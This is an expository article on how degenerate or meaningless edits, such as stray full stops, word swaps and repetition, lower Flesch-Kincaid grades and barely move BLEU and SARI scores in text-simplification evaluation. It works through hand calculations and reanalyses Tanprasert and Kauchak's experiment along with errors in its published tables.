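# How degenerate text games automatic metrics: the case of the Flesch-Kincaid readability formula

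## The Flesch-Kincaid formula and how rewritten text is scored

The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level (FKGL) formula estimates which US school grade a person must have reached to read an English text. It uses two averages, words per sentence and syllables per word. *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021) notes that medical writers use the formula to guide their drafts and that Microsoft Word includes it. Researchers also use it to compare computer programs that rewrite difficult text in plainer language, where a lower grade counts as better.

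A bad rewrite can get a lower Flesch-Kincaid grade than a good one. The table shows an invented medicine-label warning and two attempts to make it plainer.

| Version | Text | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | FKGL | Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Patients taking this medication should avoid alcohol because the combination can damage the liver. | 14 | 2.00 | 13.5 | 23.4 |
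| Good rewrite | Do not drink alcohol while you take this medicine. The mix can harm your liver. | 7.5 | 1.33 | 3.1 | 86.4 |
| Bad rewrite | Do not drink while. You take this. The mix can. Harm your. | 3 | 1.00 | −2.6 | 119.2 |

The bad version leaves out "alcohol", "medicine" and "liver". Those were the only words in the good version with more than one syllable, and they were also the ones the patient most needed. Two extra full stops cut the remainder into fragments. The formula is:

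FKGL = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

For the bad rewrite this comes to 0.39 × 3 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59, or −2.6, a grade that no school has. The last column of the table gives Flesch Reading Ease, an older formula that uses the same two averages with other weights:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

On this scale, a higher score is better. The scale nominally runs from 0 to 100, but real text can fall outside that range. Flesch's *How to Write Plain English* lists scores from 92 for comics down to −6 for the Internal Revenue Code. The bad rewrite scores above 100.

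### Where the formulas came from

Rudolf Flesch was an Austrian lawyer who came to the United States as a refugee and earned a doctorate in educational research at Columbia University in 1943. His dissertation contained his first readability formula, which used sentence length, affixes (prefixes and suffixes) and references to people. He measured difficulty with the McCall-Crabbs Standard Test Lessons in Reading, a set of 376 passages for children in grades 3 to 7, each with eight questions. The formula predicted the grade of the children who could answer at least 75% of the questions on a passage.

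Flesch (1948), in *A new readability yardstick*, created Reading Ease by replacing the count of affixes with a count of syllables. He later explained that syllables were easier to count and gave statistically about the same results. According to DuBay (2004), in *The Principles of Readability*, Reading Ease has a correlation of .70 with the 1925 edition of the McCall-Crabbs lessons and .64 with the 1950 edition. A correlation of .70 means that the formula accounts for about half of the variation in difficulty between passages. That is respectable for two simple counts, but the lessons were a weak standard to test against. Bruce, Rubin and Starr (1981), in *Why Readability Formulas Fail*, point out that the lessons were only practice exercises and that their makers never meant them to measure how hard a text is.

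The US Navy developed FKGL because its manuals were too hard for the people who had to work from them. In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) tested 531 enlisted personnel at four technical schools, most of them recent high-school graduates with less than six months' service. Each person took a standard reading test, which gave their reading ability as a school grade. Each then read nine of 18 passages from training manuals, on subjects such as welding, fog and when to salute, and filled in the blanks where the researchers had deleted every fifth word (a "cloze" test).

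Each passage received the grade at which half of the readers filled in at least 35% of the blanks correctly. Earlier research had equated a cloze score of 35 to 40% with about 75% on multiple-choice questions, the standard Flesch had used. The 18 passages received grades from 5.5 to 16.3. Kincaid and colleagues then predicted these grades from the two averages using multiple regression, a statistical method for finding the weights that best predict an outcome, and got weights of 0.39 and 11.8.

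The researchers wrote that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade level, but their own results look worse than that. On the 18 passages used to fit the new formula, it came within one grade of the measured level for five and missed by more than three grades for another five. A passage on rope-making, for example, had a measured grade of 16.1 and a formula grade of 11.8. The researchers also described the formula as specifically for Navy use, a restriction that later users have mostly ignored.

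(Anyone who checks Reading Ease against the Navy report will find a syllable weight of .836 per hundred words. Flesch's 84.6 per word corresponds to .846, so this appears to be a misprint.)

### What the formulas take for granted

Both formulas predict how hard people will find a text written by a competent person to tell them something, and in such a text the two averages are useful clues. Flesch reasoned that readers hold ideas in suspense until the next major punctuation mark, so longer sentences take more mental work. He was probably at least partly right. But texts on difficult subjects also tend to have longer sentences and words, and the formulas cannot separate the effect of length from that of the subject. Anderson and Davison (1986), in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, argue that the formulas measure features that are at best correlated with difficulty,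 and that they do not explain what causes it. They add that the leading researchers on readability formulas had warned against using them to revise texts, and that publishers took little notice.

Bruce and colleagues say a readability formula is valid only if the text is "honestly written", meaning that the writer had some purpose other than satisfying the formula.

Where that condition holds, FKGL can still give sensible scores. DuBay, who defends the formulas, stresses that their scores have correlated well with reading tests from the beginning. *PlainPairs* (2026), a collection of medical texts with separate versions for patients and professionals, includes 131 pairs of English cancer summaries. FKGL scored the patient version lower in every pair, by a median of 4.84 grades. The scores do not show that patients understood the summaries, but they do identify the version that the writers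 meant to be easier.

Tanprasert and Kauchak observe that people wrote all the passages behind both formulas, and that the formulas' makers could assume the text was mostly free of errors. A program, however, may drop the verb, repeat a phrase or stop halfway through a clause. The official counting rules do not guard against these errors. Under the Navy instructions, a fragment counts as a sentence, so "Where did he go?" and the answer "Home." make two. That is reasonable for dialogue between people, but it also means that the bad rewrite in the table has four sentences.

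The formula also has a limitation with good text, because syllable counts are a poor guide to how hard an idea is. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026), a study of computer-generated health summaries, gives the example of "ptosis", the medical term for a drooping eyelid. The word has two syllables, the same number as "eyelid".

### How people and programs judge a rewrite

Text simplification rewrites a text so that more people can understand it, while keeping as much of the content as possible. Plain-language summarisation also shortens the text. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, for example, publishes plain-language summaries for the public alongside its scientific abstracts. Both are rewriting tasks whose output has to keep the meaning of the input, so a fluent, simple text about something else would be a failure.

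Human judges therefore usually rate a simplified sentence on three separate questions:

- Fluency: is it grammatical, natural English?
- Meaning preservation (also called adequacy): how much of what the input said is still there?
- Simplicity: how easy is it?

Cardon and Doğruöz (2025), in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, report that judges typically answer on a five-point scale, though some studies use a scale from 0 to 100. There is no settled practice for whole documents. Some researchers ask yes-or-no questions, and others test whether readers can answer questions about the text. Developers use automatic metrics mainly because these evaluations take time and money, and someone who wants to compare fifty versions of a system in an afternoon cannot wait for them.

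Most of these metrics compare the output with at least one human-written rewrite, called a reference. The oldest in common use is BLEU, which researchers borrowed from machine translation. For each length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference, then combines the four shares into a score between 0 and 1. It also penalizes output that is shorter than the reference.

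Suppose the reference is "Do not drink alcohol while you take this medicine". The output "Do not have alcohol while you take this medicine" means the same thing. Eight of its nine single words match the reference, but only three of its six four-word sequences do, because the other three contain "have". Its BLEU score is 0.66. The output "Do drink alcohol while you take this medicine" means the opposite but scores 0.77, even after a penalty for being one word shorter than the reference.

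SARI, a metric designed for simplification, compares a system's output with both the input and the references. It scores which word sequences the system added, kept and deleted, and averages the three scores. If the input is "Avoid alcohol with this medication" and the reference is "Avoid alcohol with this medicine", the system should delete "medication", add "medicine" and keep the rest. An output that ends in "drug" instead gets full marks for keeping and deleting but none for adding, so it scores two-thirds when only single words are counted. The full metric also counts sequences of up to four words, and papers report it on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.

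Both metrics count "drug" as wrong when the reference has "medicine". BERTScore was an attempt to fix this. It uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then pairs each word in the output with the most similar word in the reference, and vice versa. "Drug" and "medicine" get similar numbers, so the substitution lowers the score only slightly.

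Cardon and Doğruöz find that researchers often take BLEU to indicate meaning preservation, SARI simplicity, and BERTScore both meaning preservation and fluency. They caution that the evidence for these interpretations is unclear. Unlike these metrics, FKGL needs neither the input nor a reference, which makes it very easy to run. But it also means a system could replace the medicine warning with a nursery rhyme and get an excellent score.

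### Gaming and degenerate output

Tanprasert and Kauchak call a metric "gameable" if changes to a system or its output can improve the score without improving the actual quality. Gaming can be unintentional. The clearest cases involve degenerate output, text that obviously fails at the task, for example by repeating itself, copying the input, deleting most of it or breaking up its sentences. Because such output is clearly bad, an improved score is direct evidence against the metric.

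The simplest way to game FKGL is to edit the text on purpose. Kincaid and colleagues noted in 1975 that it is "fairly simple to simply cut sentences in two" when a formula includes sentence length. They acknowledged that two other military formulas of the time had the advantage of leaving sentence length out, but they kept it because it improved the predictions. In a close relative of FKGL, adding sentence length raised the share of variation explained from 41.6% to 57.6%.

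Flesch recommended shorter sentences, telling writers to "sprinkle periods over your piece of writing". He was addressing people, who could be expected to turn each clause into a proper sentence. A program can add periods without doing this, and Tanprasert and Kauchak showed that meaningless edits are enough to lower the score.

Gaming can also be unintentional. Some simplification programs are designed to split long sentences, which tends to improve their FKGL scores whether or not the splits help a reader. Tanprasert and Kauchak regard this as more worrying than deliberate manipulation. That seems right, since a developer who hasn't tried to manipulate the score has no particular reason to distrust a good result.

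Finally, developers can train a system on the score. Cardon and Doğruöz describe a 2023 model by Flores and colleagues in which FKGL, kept within a range of 4 to 20, is part of the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. This training strengthens whatever habits lower the score. Some of those habits will be good writing, but the formula does not exclude bad ones.

### FKGL in current research

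FKGL is still used regularly, despite evidence that it agrees only weakly with human ratings. Some systems use it as a target as well as a measurement. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes MediClear, a program that answers patients' questions about diabetes. MediClear computes the FKGL of each draft answer. If the grade is above 6, it checks whether long sentences or long words are the main cause and asks the language model to try again, up to three times. Over 30 questions, the average grade was 4.27, compared with 7.08 for answers without the simplification step. Kafle and colleagues present this as evidence of better readability, alongside a small study in which ten people rated the answers.

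Other papers report FKGL alongside other metrics. In *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification*, Marturi and Elwazzan (2025) describe their entry in a shared task on simplifying Cochrane abstracts. SARI was the only official metric, but they include FKGL in every results table, while noting that it doesn't measure whether the text is correct. On one test set of 37 abstracts, the originals averaged grade 13.54, the human-written references 11.73, and the output of their sentence-by-sentence system 7.77, almost four grades easier than the references by this measure.

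Much of the difference probably came from sentence length, judging by other figures in the same table. The system's output was about half as long as the originals (a ratio of 0.48) but had almost as many sentences (0.97), so its sentences were roughly half as long. The human writers cut the text nearly as much, to 0.56 of its length, but used about a third fewer sentences.

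## What repetition, full stops and word order do to the score

FKGL depends on only three counts (words, sentences and syllables), so anyone can work out by hand what an edit will do to it. Take an invented line from a hospital record:

> The physician told the patient to take one tablet each morning with water and return to the hospital on Monday.

The sentence has 20 words and 30 syllables, or 1.5 syllables per word. Its grade is 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59, or 9.91. The table gives the same calculation after six edits, none of which improves the sentence.

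| Edit | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Calculation | FKGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1 | 30 | 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 | 9.91 |
| Full stop after "each" | 20 | 2 | 30 | 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 | 6.01 |
| "Physician" becomes "the" | 20 | 1 | 28 | 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.4 − 15.59 | 8.73 |
| Both of these edits | 20 | 2 | 28 | 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 1.4 − 15.59 | 4.83 |
| One extra "the" | 21 | 1 | 31 | 0.39 × 21 + 11.8 × 1.476 − 15.59 | 10.02 |
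| Words shuffled | 20 | 1 | 30 | 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 | 9.91 |
| "One tablet" becomes "ten tablets" | 20 | 1 | 30 | 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 | 9.91 |

### Full stops

With the full stop after "each", the second half is "Morning with water and return to the hospital on Monday", which is not a sentence, but the grade still drops by 3.9. A stop in any of the 19 gaps between words gives the same grade, 6.01, whether it comes after "water", where an editor might consider one, or after the first "The".

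Cutting a sentence of W words in two lowers the grade by 0.39 × W/2, so splitting the longest sentences lowers it most. Each further stop has a smaller effect: a second lowers the example's grade to 4.71 and a third to 4.06. A stop after every word ("The. Physician. Told.") gives a grade of 2.50, the lowest that stops alone can achieve, because they do not change the syllables.

Ordinary differences in punctuation can have effects just as large. In 2015 the Boston Globe reported that Donald Trump's speech announcing his presidential campaign was at a fourth-grade level. The linguist Mark Liberman responded in Language Log's *More Flesch-Kincaid grade-level nonsense* by punctuating one passage of the speech in three ways without changing the words. It scored 4.4 as six sentences, 8.5 as three, and 12.5 as two. All three versions are acceptable English, and because Trump had improvised the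 remarks, whoever typed the transcript chose the punctuation.

Liberman's second and third versions differ only in that a semicolon replaces one full stop. UXmatters' *Readability Formulas* (2019), an article by two specialists in document design, notes that some programs may count a semicolon as the end of a sentence. Such a program would give both versions the same grade. Programs can also differ on whether "2019" has one syllable or four, a question raised in the same article.

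Lists cause a similar problem. The article uses the example of a US government notice on importing animals, which asks for five pieces of information. Written as a single sentence, the notice has 61 words, and sentence length alone adds 23.8 grades to its score. With a full stop after the introduction and after each of the five items, the same words would count as six sentences, and sentence length would add only 4.0. The list is probably easier to read than the long sentence, as the article argues, but the layout is the reason. In Microsoft Word, the list scored badly without the full stops and very well with them.

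A program can also mistake the full stop in an abbreviation for the end of a sentence. If the hospital example began with "Dr. Jones" instead of "The physician", its correct grade would be 9.32, but a program that counted the stop after "Dr" as a sentence ending would report 5.42. *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), recommends removing embedded punctuation, headings and bullet points that are not full sentences before running the software. This is sensible for one report, but someone scoring thousands of machine-written texts is unlikely to check each one by hand, and automatic cleaning would have to distinguish stops that end sentences from those that don't.

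Splitting a sentence can do harm even when both halves are good sentences. Bruce and colleagues discuss a schoolbook passage about a tree that survives a fire. In the original sentence, the tree heals its wounds "by growing new bark over the burned part". Revisers trying to satisfy readability formulas ended the sentence after "wounds" and began another: "It will grow new bark over the burned part." By a hand count, the grade falls from 8.26 to 3.35. But without the word "by", the passage no longer states that growing bark is how the tree heals, so the reader has to infer it.

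### Shorter words and extra words

Replacing "physician" with "the" removes two syllables, which lowers the average from 1.5 to 1.4 and the grade by 1.18. The sentence now begins "The the told the patient", and nobody can tell who gave the instruction. Removing any two syllables this way has the same effect, so replacing "hospital" with "the" would also give 8.73. A competent editor could get a similar reduction by changing "physician" to "doctor" (9.32) or "nurse" (8.73), although "nurse" would probably be false.

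Adding a short word is less reliable, because it lowers the average number of syllables but makes the sentence longer. Suppose that a one-sentence text has W words and an average of σ syllables per word, so that it has σW syllables in all. One more word of one syllable makes W + 1 words and σW + 1 syllables. The change in the grade is therefore:

0.39 × (W + 1) + 11.8 × (σW + 1)/(W + 1) − 0.39 × W − 11.8 × σ

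= 0.39 − 11.8 × (σ − 1)/(W + 1)

An extra "the" adds 0.39 to the grade by lengthening the sentence, but it also lowers the grade by reducing the average number of syllables per word. For the hospital sentence this reduction is 11.8 × 0.5/21, or 0.28, so the grade rises by 0.11, to 10.02.

Adding a meaningless "the" to a sentence lowers its grade only if W + 1 is less than about 30.3 × (σ − 1), where W is the sentence's original word count and σ is its original average number of syllables per word. The sentence can therefore have at most 14 words at 1.5 syllables per word, and at most 29 at 2.0. The medicine-label warning that opened the previous section had 14 words and 2.0 syllables per word, so adding one "the" would lower its grade from 13.5 to 13.1. Adding seven would lower it to 12.3, and each one after that would raise it.

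The same rule holds for a longer text if every sentence gets one extra word and W is the average sentence length. Tanprasert and Kauchak added "the" to every sentence of a real system's output, which averaged 14.4 words per sentence and 1.28 syllables per word. The grade rose from 5.02 to 5.19, as the equation predicts.

The extra "the" raises the hospital sentence's Flesch Reading Ease from 59.6 to 60.6, which means easier, while Flesch-Kincaid rates the sentence as harder, and a developer could report either result. Both formulas use the same two averages, but Reading Ease puts relatively more weight on syllables.

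### Word order and meaning

Shuffling the words leaves all three counts unchanged. "Water the on tablet to physician one Monday and the told hospital each return patient with to take morning the" scores 9.91, the same as the original. So does the grammatical sentence in which the patient tells the physician to take the tablet. Changing "one tablet" to "ten tablets" also keeps the grade at 9.91. This may be the worst edit, because a reader would notice the shuffled words at once, but the sentence with the tenfold dose is fluent and as simple as the original. Finding the error requires comparing the sentence with the input, which FKGL does not use.

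The score also doesn't depend on whether readers know the words, as with "ptosis" and "eyelid" in the previous section. On a blog for Bank of England staff, Warburton and Brookes (2025) compared two sentences that each contain every letter of the alphabet. "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" scored 2.3. "Cwm fjord-bank glyphs vext quiz", which almost nobody could understand, scored 0.5. That score requires counting "fjord-bank" as one word of two syllables. With a space instead of the hyphen, the sentence would have six words of one syllable each and score −1.45.

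A program can score text even when its letters don't form words. Liberman cites a German poem that scored 3.9 after someone shifted every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. A program can score such text because it often has to guess how many syllables a word has from its spelling, for example by counting groups of vowels.

One reader of Liberman's post objected that failure on gibberish proves little, and that the formula should be judged on real words that people wrote. This is a fair point for a newspaper story about speeches, and Liberman replied that punctuation was the bigger problem there. The objection is much less reassuring for someone testing a rewriting program, since the test is supposed to catch broken output.

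Other measures do respond to these differences. Warburton and Brookes scored their two sentences on how widely people know the words and on how expected each word is in its context, and the fox sentence scored as easier on both. A measure of expectedness should also react to shuffling. They also tried the average distance between grammatically related words, reasoning that readers work harder when those words are far apart. But in testimony by the heads of the US central bank, longer distances were followed by calmer markets, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest that the longer distances came from subordinate clauses that made the message clearer. If so, a measure that takes account of word order can still rate clearer text as harder to read.

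### Repetition

A program that prints its whole summary fifty times gets the same FKGL as one that prints it once, because repeating a whole text changes neither average. Two copies of the hospital sentence, for example, have 40 words, 60 syllables and two sentences, so the grade is still 9.91.

Repeating only part of a text does change the score, and the direction depends on which part. Suppose that a program adds the empty sentence "It is so." to the end of the hospital sentence. Each copy brings three words, three syllables and one full stop. After n copies the grade is:

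0.39 × (20 + 3n)/(1 + n) + 11.8 × (30 + 3n)/(20 + 3n) − 15.59

| Copies of "It is so." | Words | Sentences | Syllables | FKGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 | 30 | 9.91 |
| 1 | 23 | 2 | 33 | 5.83 |
| 5 | 35 | 6 | 45 | 1.86 |
| 20 | 80 | 21 | 90 | −0.83 |
| 100 | 320 | 101 | 330 | −2.19 |

The first copy of "It is so." lowers the grade by far the most, because it cuts the average sentence length from 20 words to 11.5. The hospital sentence is unchanged and no easier to read. With each further copy, the hospital sentence has less effect on the averages, and the grade approaches that of "It is so." alone, which is 0.39 × 3 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59, or −2.62.

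In general, as the program keeps repeating a text, the score approaches that text's own grade, though not always directly. The one-word sentence "Hospital." has three syllables and a grade of 20.2. Adding it once to the example still improves the score, from 9.91 to 7.05, because the extra full stop outweighs the extra syllables. A second copy lowers the grade to 6.58. Further copies raise it, and it passes 9.91 with the thirteenth.

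Repetition without full stops does raise the grade, because it makes the sentence longer. If the program gets stuck on the last two words and writes "on Monday on Monday on Monday", each extra copy adds two words to the sentence and keeps syllables per word at 1.5, so the grade rises by 0.78. Ten extra copies bring it to 17.71. Here FKGL does penalise a fault, but it would give the same penalty for twenty useful words with the same number of syllables.

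Meaningless repetition can get a good score, but only if the sentences are short. The word "the" written twenty times without a full stop scores 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59, or 4.01, almost six grades better than the hospital sentence. At about 35 repeats it matches the hospital sentence, and at forty it scores 11.81, which is worse. A program that loops can therefore get an excellent or a terrible grade depending on whether the loop includes a full stop.

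A text gets the lowest possible grade when every sentence is a single word of one syllable, such as "Go. Go. Go." Neither words per sentence nor syllables per word can average less than 1, so the lowest grade is 0.39 + 11.8 − 15.59, or −3.40. The same text gets the maximum Reading Ease score, 121.22. Both scores are the same for one "Go." as for a million. The grade has no upper limit, because a sentence can always be longer.

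Deleting text can work as well as adding it. For example, cutting the hospital sentence off after "morning" gives a score of 5.86 but removes the mention of the return visit.

### What happens in long texts

Users of FKGL know that it is unstable on short passages, and they usually compensate by scoring more text. This reduces the effect of a single stray full stop, but the formula uses no more information about each word. *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (Ehara, 2026) derives the value that the score approaches as a text grows.

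Ehara starts from a topic model, which treats each document as a mixture of topics. Each topic is a list of words and their probabilities. A topic about medicine, for example, would give "tablet" a higher probability than a topic about sailing. Ehara adds an end-of-sentence marker to the list, as if it were another word. The model then produces a document by drawing words and markers at random, in proportions set by the document's mixture.

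Let e be the probability that a draw is an end marker, and y the average number of syllables per draw, with a marker counting as zero. As the text gets longer, its grade converges to:

0.39 × (1 − e)/e + 11.8 × y/(1 − e) − 15.59

The fraction (1 − e)/e is words per sentence, and y/(1 − e) is syllables per word. The hospital sentence, treated as 20 words and one marker, has e = 1/21 and y = 30/21, which gives 9.91 again. A model with 100 topics describes each document by 100 proportions, but only the rates e and y affect the limit. Documents on different subjects therefore get the same grade if their rates match. They can also get the same grade with different rates, since ten extra words per sentence offset a drop of 0.33 syllables per word.

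Ehara shows that the limit also holds when words depend on their neighbours, as they do in real writing, provided that the text's overall statistics stay stable throughout. Word order can affect how quickly the score settles, but not the value it settles on. The random error shrinks with the square root of the text's length, so halving the error takes about four times as much text.

The same analysis explains why a little padding can lower the score so much. Ehara points out that a chapter that is half easy narrative and half hard exposition does not receive the average of the two grades. Suppose the easy half has 300 words, with 10 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word, and the hard half has 300 words, with 30 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word. Separately they score 3.65 and 14.99, which average 9.32. Together they score 7.37. The easy half supplies 30 of the 40 sentences,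 so it affects the average sentence length more than its share of the words would suggest. A program can exploit this by adding very short sentences around the hard material without simplifying any of it.

Ehara also tested how far vocabulary predicts FKGL in real documents, using the Brown corpus (500 American texts of about 2,000 words each) and 3,021 texts from the written part of the British National Corpus, with a median length of 31,040 words. Ehara used a topic model to predict the grade of each text's second half from only the content words in its first half, leaving out punctuation and common words such as "the". The correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.78 in the Brown corpus and 0.88 in the British one.

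The topics themselves may contribute little to the prediction. In the Brown corpus, the average syllable count of the content words in the first half alone predicted the second half's grade as well as the topic model did (0.78). In the British corpus, it did slightly worse than the topic model (0.85). "Topic" is also a loose term here, because the model cannot separate a document's subject from its genre or style.

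Ehara says that none of this proves the formula fails to measure readability. Vocabulary may reflect real difficulty, as when the words in a children's book make it easier to read, and the study includes no human judgements to check the scores against. But the mathematics means that a language model can lower the FKGL grade of a long text by moving towards subjects and styles with shorter words and sentences. Anyone who uses FKGL to check the model's writing cannot tell from the grade alone whether it has done this or explained the original subject more simply.

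## An experiment with six meaningless edits to five systems' output

Tanprasert and Kauchak made edits like those in the hospital example to the output of real simplification systems, about a thousand sentences at a time. They recorded BLEU, SARI and FKGL because papers usually report several metrics together. If the edits had ruined the BLEU and SARI scores, readers would have had a warning.

### The systems, the test set and the edits

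The output came from five systems that Zhang and Lapata (2017), in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had compared. All five predate today's large language models and are now of historical interest:

- PBMT-R (2012) used phrase-based machine translation, treating difficult and simple English as if they were two languages.
- Hybrid (2014) could split sentences and delete parts of them, guided by an analysis of their meaning, before a translation step like PBMT-R's.
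- EncDecA was a small neural network that read a sentence and wrote a new one word by word.
- Dress was the same kind of network with further training, in which it received a reward for simple, fluent output that stayed close to the input.
- Dress-Ls added a component for substituting simpler words.

The test sentences came from Newsela, a collection of 1,130 news articles. Professional editors had produced four simpler versions of every article, each aimed at a different school grade. Zhang and Lapata kept the last 30 articles for testing, which gave 1,076 original sentences paired with simpler references.

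Tanprasert and Kauchak applied six edits to each system's output. They edited a random 10% of the sentences, then 20%, and so on up to all of them. Because most of the edits involve chance, they repeated every test 100 times and averaged the scores. The table gives their results for Dress-Ls with every sentence edited. The examples apply each edit to part of a sentence that Dress-Ls produced.

| Edit | Example | FKGL | BLEU | SARI |
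|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The main goal of education is to develop citizens with lots of skills. | 5.024 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Add a full stop at random | The main goal of. Education is to develop citizens with lots of skills. | 1.415 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
| Add "the" at random | The main goal of education is to the develop citizens with lots of skills. | 5.192 | 0.199 | 0.362 |
| Replace the longest word with "the" | The main goal of the is to develop citizens with lots of skills. | 3.624 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
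| Replace a random word with a full stop | The main goal of education is to. Citizens with lots of skills. | 1.436 | 0.198 | 0.360 |
| Replace a random word with "the" | The main goal of education is to develop citizens the lots of skills. | 4.700 | 0.199 | 0.361 |
| Add a full stop and replace the longest word | The main. Goal of the is to develop citizens with lots of skills. | 0.164 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

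### What happened to the scores

Adding one random full stop per sentence lowered the output from a fifth-grade level to a first-grade level. Replacing the longest word as well brought the grade almost to zero, and to −0.067 for Hybrid's output. Tanprasert and Kauchak write that a developer could reach an "arbitrarily low" grade this way. That is a slight exaggeration, since the formula's minimum is −3.40, but more full stops would certainly have lowered these grades further.

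The most damaging result for FKGL involves much lighter editing. Before any edits, Hybrid had the best (lowest) grade, 4.775, followed by Dress and then Dress-Ls. Inserting a random full stop in only 10% of Dress-Ls's sentences, about 108 of them, lowered its grade to 4.543 and moved it into first place. The paper's main results table lists worse unedited grades for Hybrid and EncDecA (5.757). Neither that table nor the appendix lists unedited grades for Dress and PBMT-R, but their average sentence and word lengths imply about 4.93 and 8.38, which are also worse. An exact calculation shows that full stops in about 5% of the sentences would have been enough.

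Dress-Ls had the best BLEU and SARI scores of the five systems both before and after this edit. Its BLEU score fell from 0.237 to 0.233, while the next best system, Dress, had about 0.227. A paper reporting these numbers would have shown Dress-Ls winning on every metric, with no sign that a tenth of its sentences were broken.

Heavier editing would have been easier to notice because it lowered BLEU scores. Tanprasert and Kauchak conclude that their edits have "negligible effects" on BLEU and SARI, which is fair for BLEU when 10% of sentences are edited but not when all of them are. Inserting a full stop in every sentence cut Dress-Ls's BLEU score by 18%, which would have dropped it from first place to third. The combined edit cut the score by 28%, which would have dropped it to fourth. BLEU fell because a stray word or stop breaks up the longer word sequences that the output shares with the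 reference. With the stops, the share of single words that matched fell only from 0.459 to 0.430, but the share of four-word sequences that matched fell from 0.138 to 0.100.

No human rated the edited text, so the experiment cannot show how closely FKGL follows human ratings in general. The main claim hardly needs such ratings, since "The main goal of. Education is" is clearly no improvement. *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (2023) cites Tanprasert and Kauchak's paper among its evidence that common metrics correlate poorly with human judgements of simplicity, but they did not measure that correlation. Zhang and Lapata had collected human ratings of the unedited output. Hybrid, whose outputs included "one hitch the purpose is to develop citizens," had the best FKGL grade of the five systems but the worst overall human rating.

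### Why SARI hardly moved

None of the edits changed any system's SARI score by more than 0.004. Tanprasert and Kauchak describe BLEU and SARI as "relatively resilient" to their edits, though they add that this does not make either metric reliable. For SARI, "insensitive" would be a better word, because the score from a metric that compares output with a good rewrite should fall when the output gets worse.

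Tanprasert and Kauchak published SARI's adding, keeping and deleting scores separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. Averaging over the four lengths gives the following for Dress-Ls:

| Part of SARI | Unedited | Full stop added and longest word replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| Keeping | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Deleting | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| Average of the three | 0.362 | 0.360 |

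The deletion score makes up about 90% of the total. Even if Dress-Ls had scored zero for both adding and keeping, its SARI would still have been 0.327.

SARI's deletion score here is the share of word sequences dropped by the system that are also missing from the references. A stray full stop breaks every sequence that runs across it, so SARI counts those sequences as deleted. Most of these accidental deletions count as correct because the references contain few of the input's longer sequences.

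Adding "the" raised the score for adding single words from 0.038 to 0.052, because "the" is so common that it often matches a word in the reference. It lowered the scores for adding longer sequences, so the average stayed at 0.030.

These SARI figures may also be wrong. Zhang and Lapata counted the edits each system made, and their counts imply that over 90% of Dress-Ls's words were copied from the input. Tanprasert and Kauchak report that 46% of its words also occur in the reference. At least 38% of its words must therefore have been in both the input and the reference, which should give a single-word keeping score of about 0.4 or more, but the published score is 0.118. One possible explanation is that the program compared the outputs with the wrong input sentences, which would make almost everything look like a correct deletion.

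The appendix also has errors. It breaks down the BLEU and SARI scores for all five systems, but the edited-text breakdowns for the four systems other than Dress-Ls repeat the Dress-Ls figures with small differences. Taken literally, they would mean that adding random full stops raised the share of Hybrid's words found in the reference from 37% to 43%. The edited-text breakdowns for those four systems are therefore unreliable. The overall scores differ between systems and do not seem to have this fault.

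SARI is sometimes more sensitive than this. In the example from the first section, the input was "Avoid alcohol with this medication" and the reference was "Avoid alcohol with this medicine". An output identical to the reference scores 1. If the output is "Avoid alcohol. With this medicine" and the full stop counts as a word, the score falls to 0.48. A five-word sentence exaggerates the effect, but the example shows that a stray full stop can lower the score a lot when the rest of the output closely matches the reference.

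### Different versions of SARI

The result also depends on the version of SARI, and the versions differ mainly in how they score deletion. Precision is the share of the system's deletions that were correct, recall is the share of the correct deletions that the system made, and F1 combines the two. Xu and colleagues, who proposed SARI in 2016, used only precision for deletion. *SiTSE* (2024), a study of simplification in Sinhala, explains that they did so because deleting too much hurts readability far more than deleting too little.

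The original Java program nevertheless used F1 for all three parts when scoring a whole test set. Alva-Manchego, Scarton and colleagues (2019) noticed the mismatch and followed the program in *EASSE*, a widely used evaluation package. Tanprasert and Kauchak describe SARI as an average of F1 scores, but their tables give precision for deletion.

Whether deletions are scored by precision or F1 can change a system's score a great deal. PBMT-R deleted less than one word per sentence on average, while the human editors deleted about ten. Only F1 penalises it for the deletions it failed to make. Zhang and Lapata's 2017 SARI scores for the five systems ran from 15.77 for PBMT-R to 30.00 for Hybrid, on a scale of 0 to 100. In the 2021 experiment, the same systems all scored between about 34.7 and 36.3, with Hybrid last instead of first. The 2017 score for Dress-Ls, 26.63, cannot include a deletion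 score of 0.98, which alone would contribute 32.7 points.

Using F1 would probably make SARI better at separating these systems, but it would not necessarily penalise stray full stops more. The medicine example with the extra stop scores 0.52 with F1 for deletion, compared with 0.48 with precision. The output still makes every deletion in the reference, so recall is perfect, which partly offsets the false deletions.

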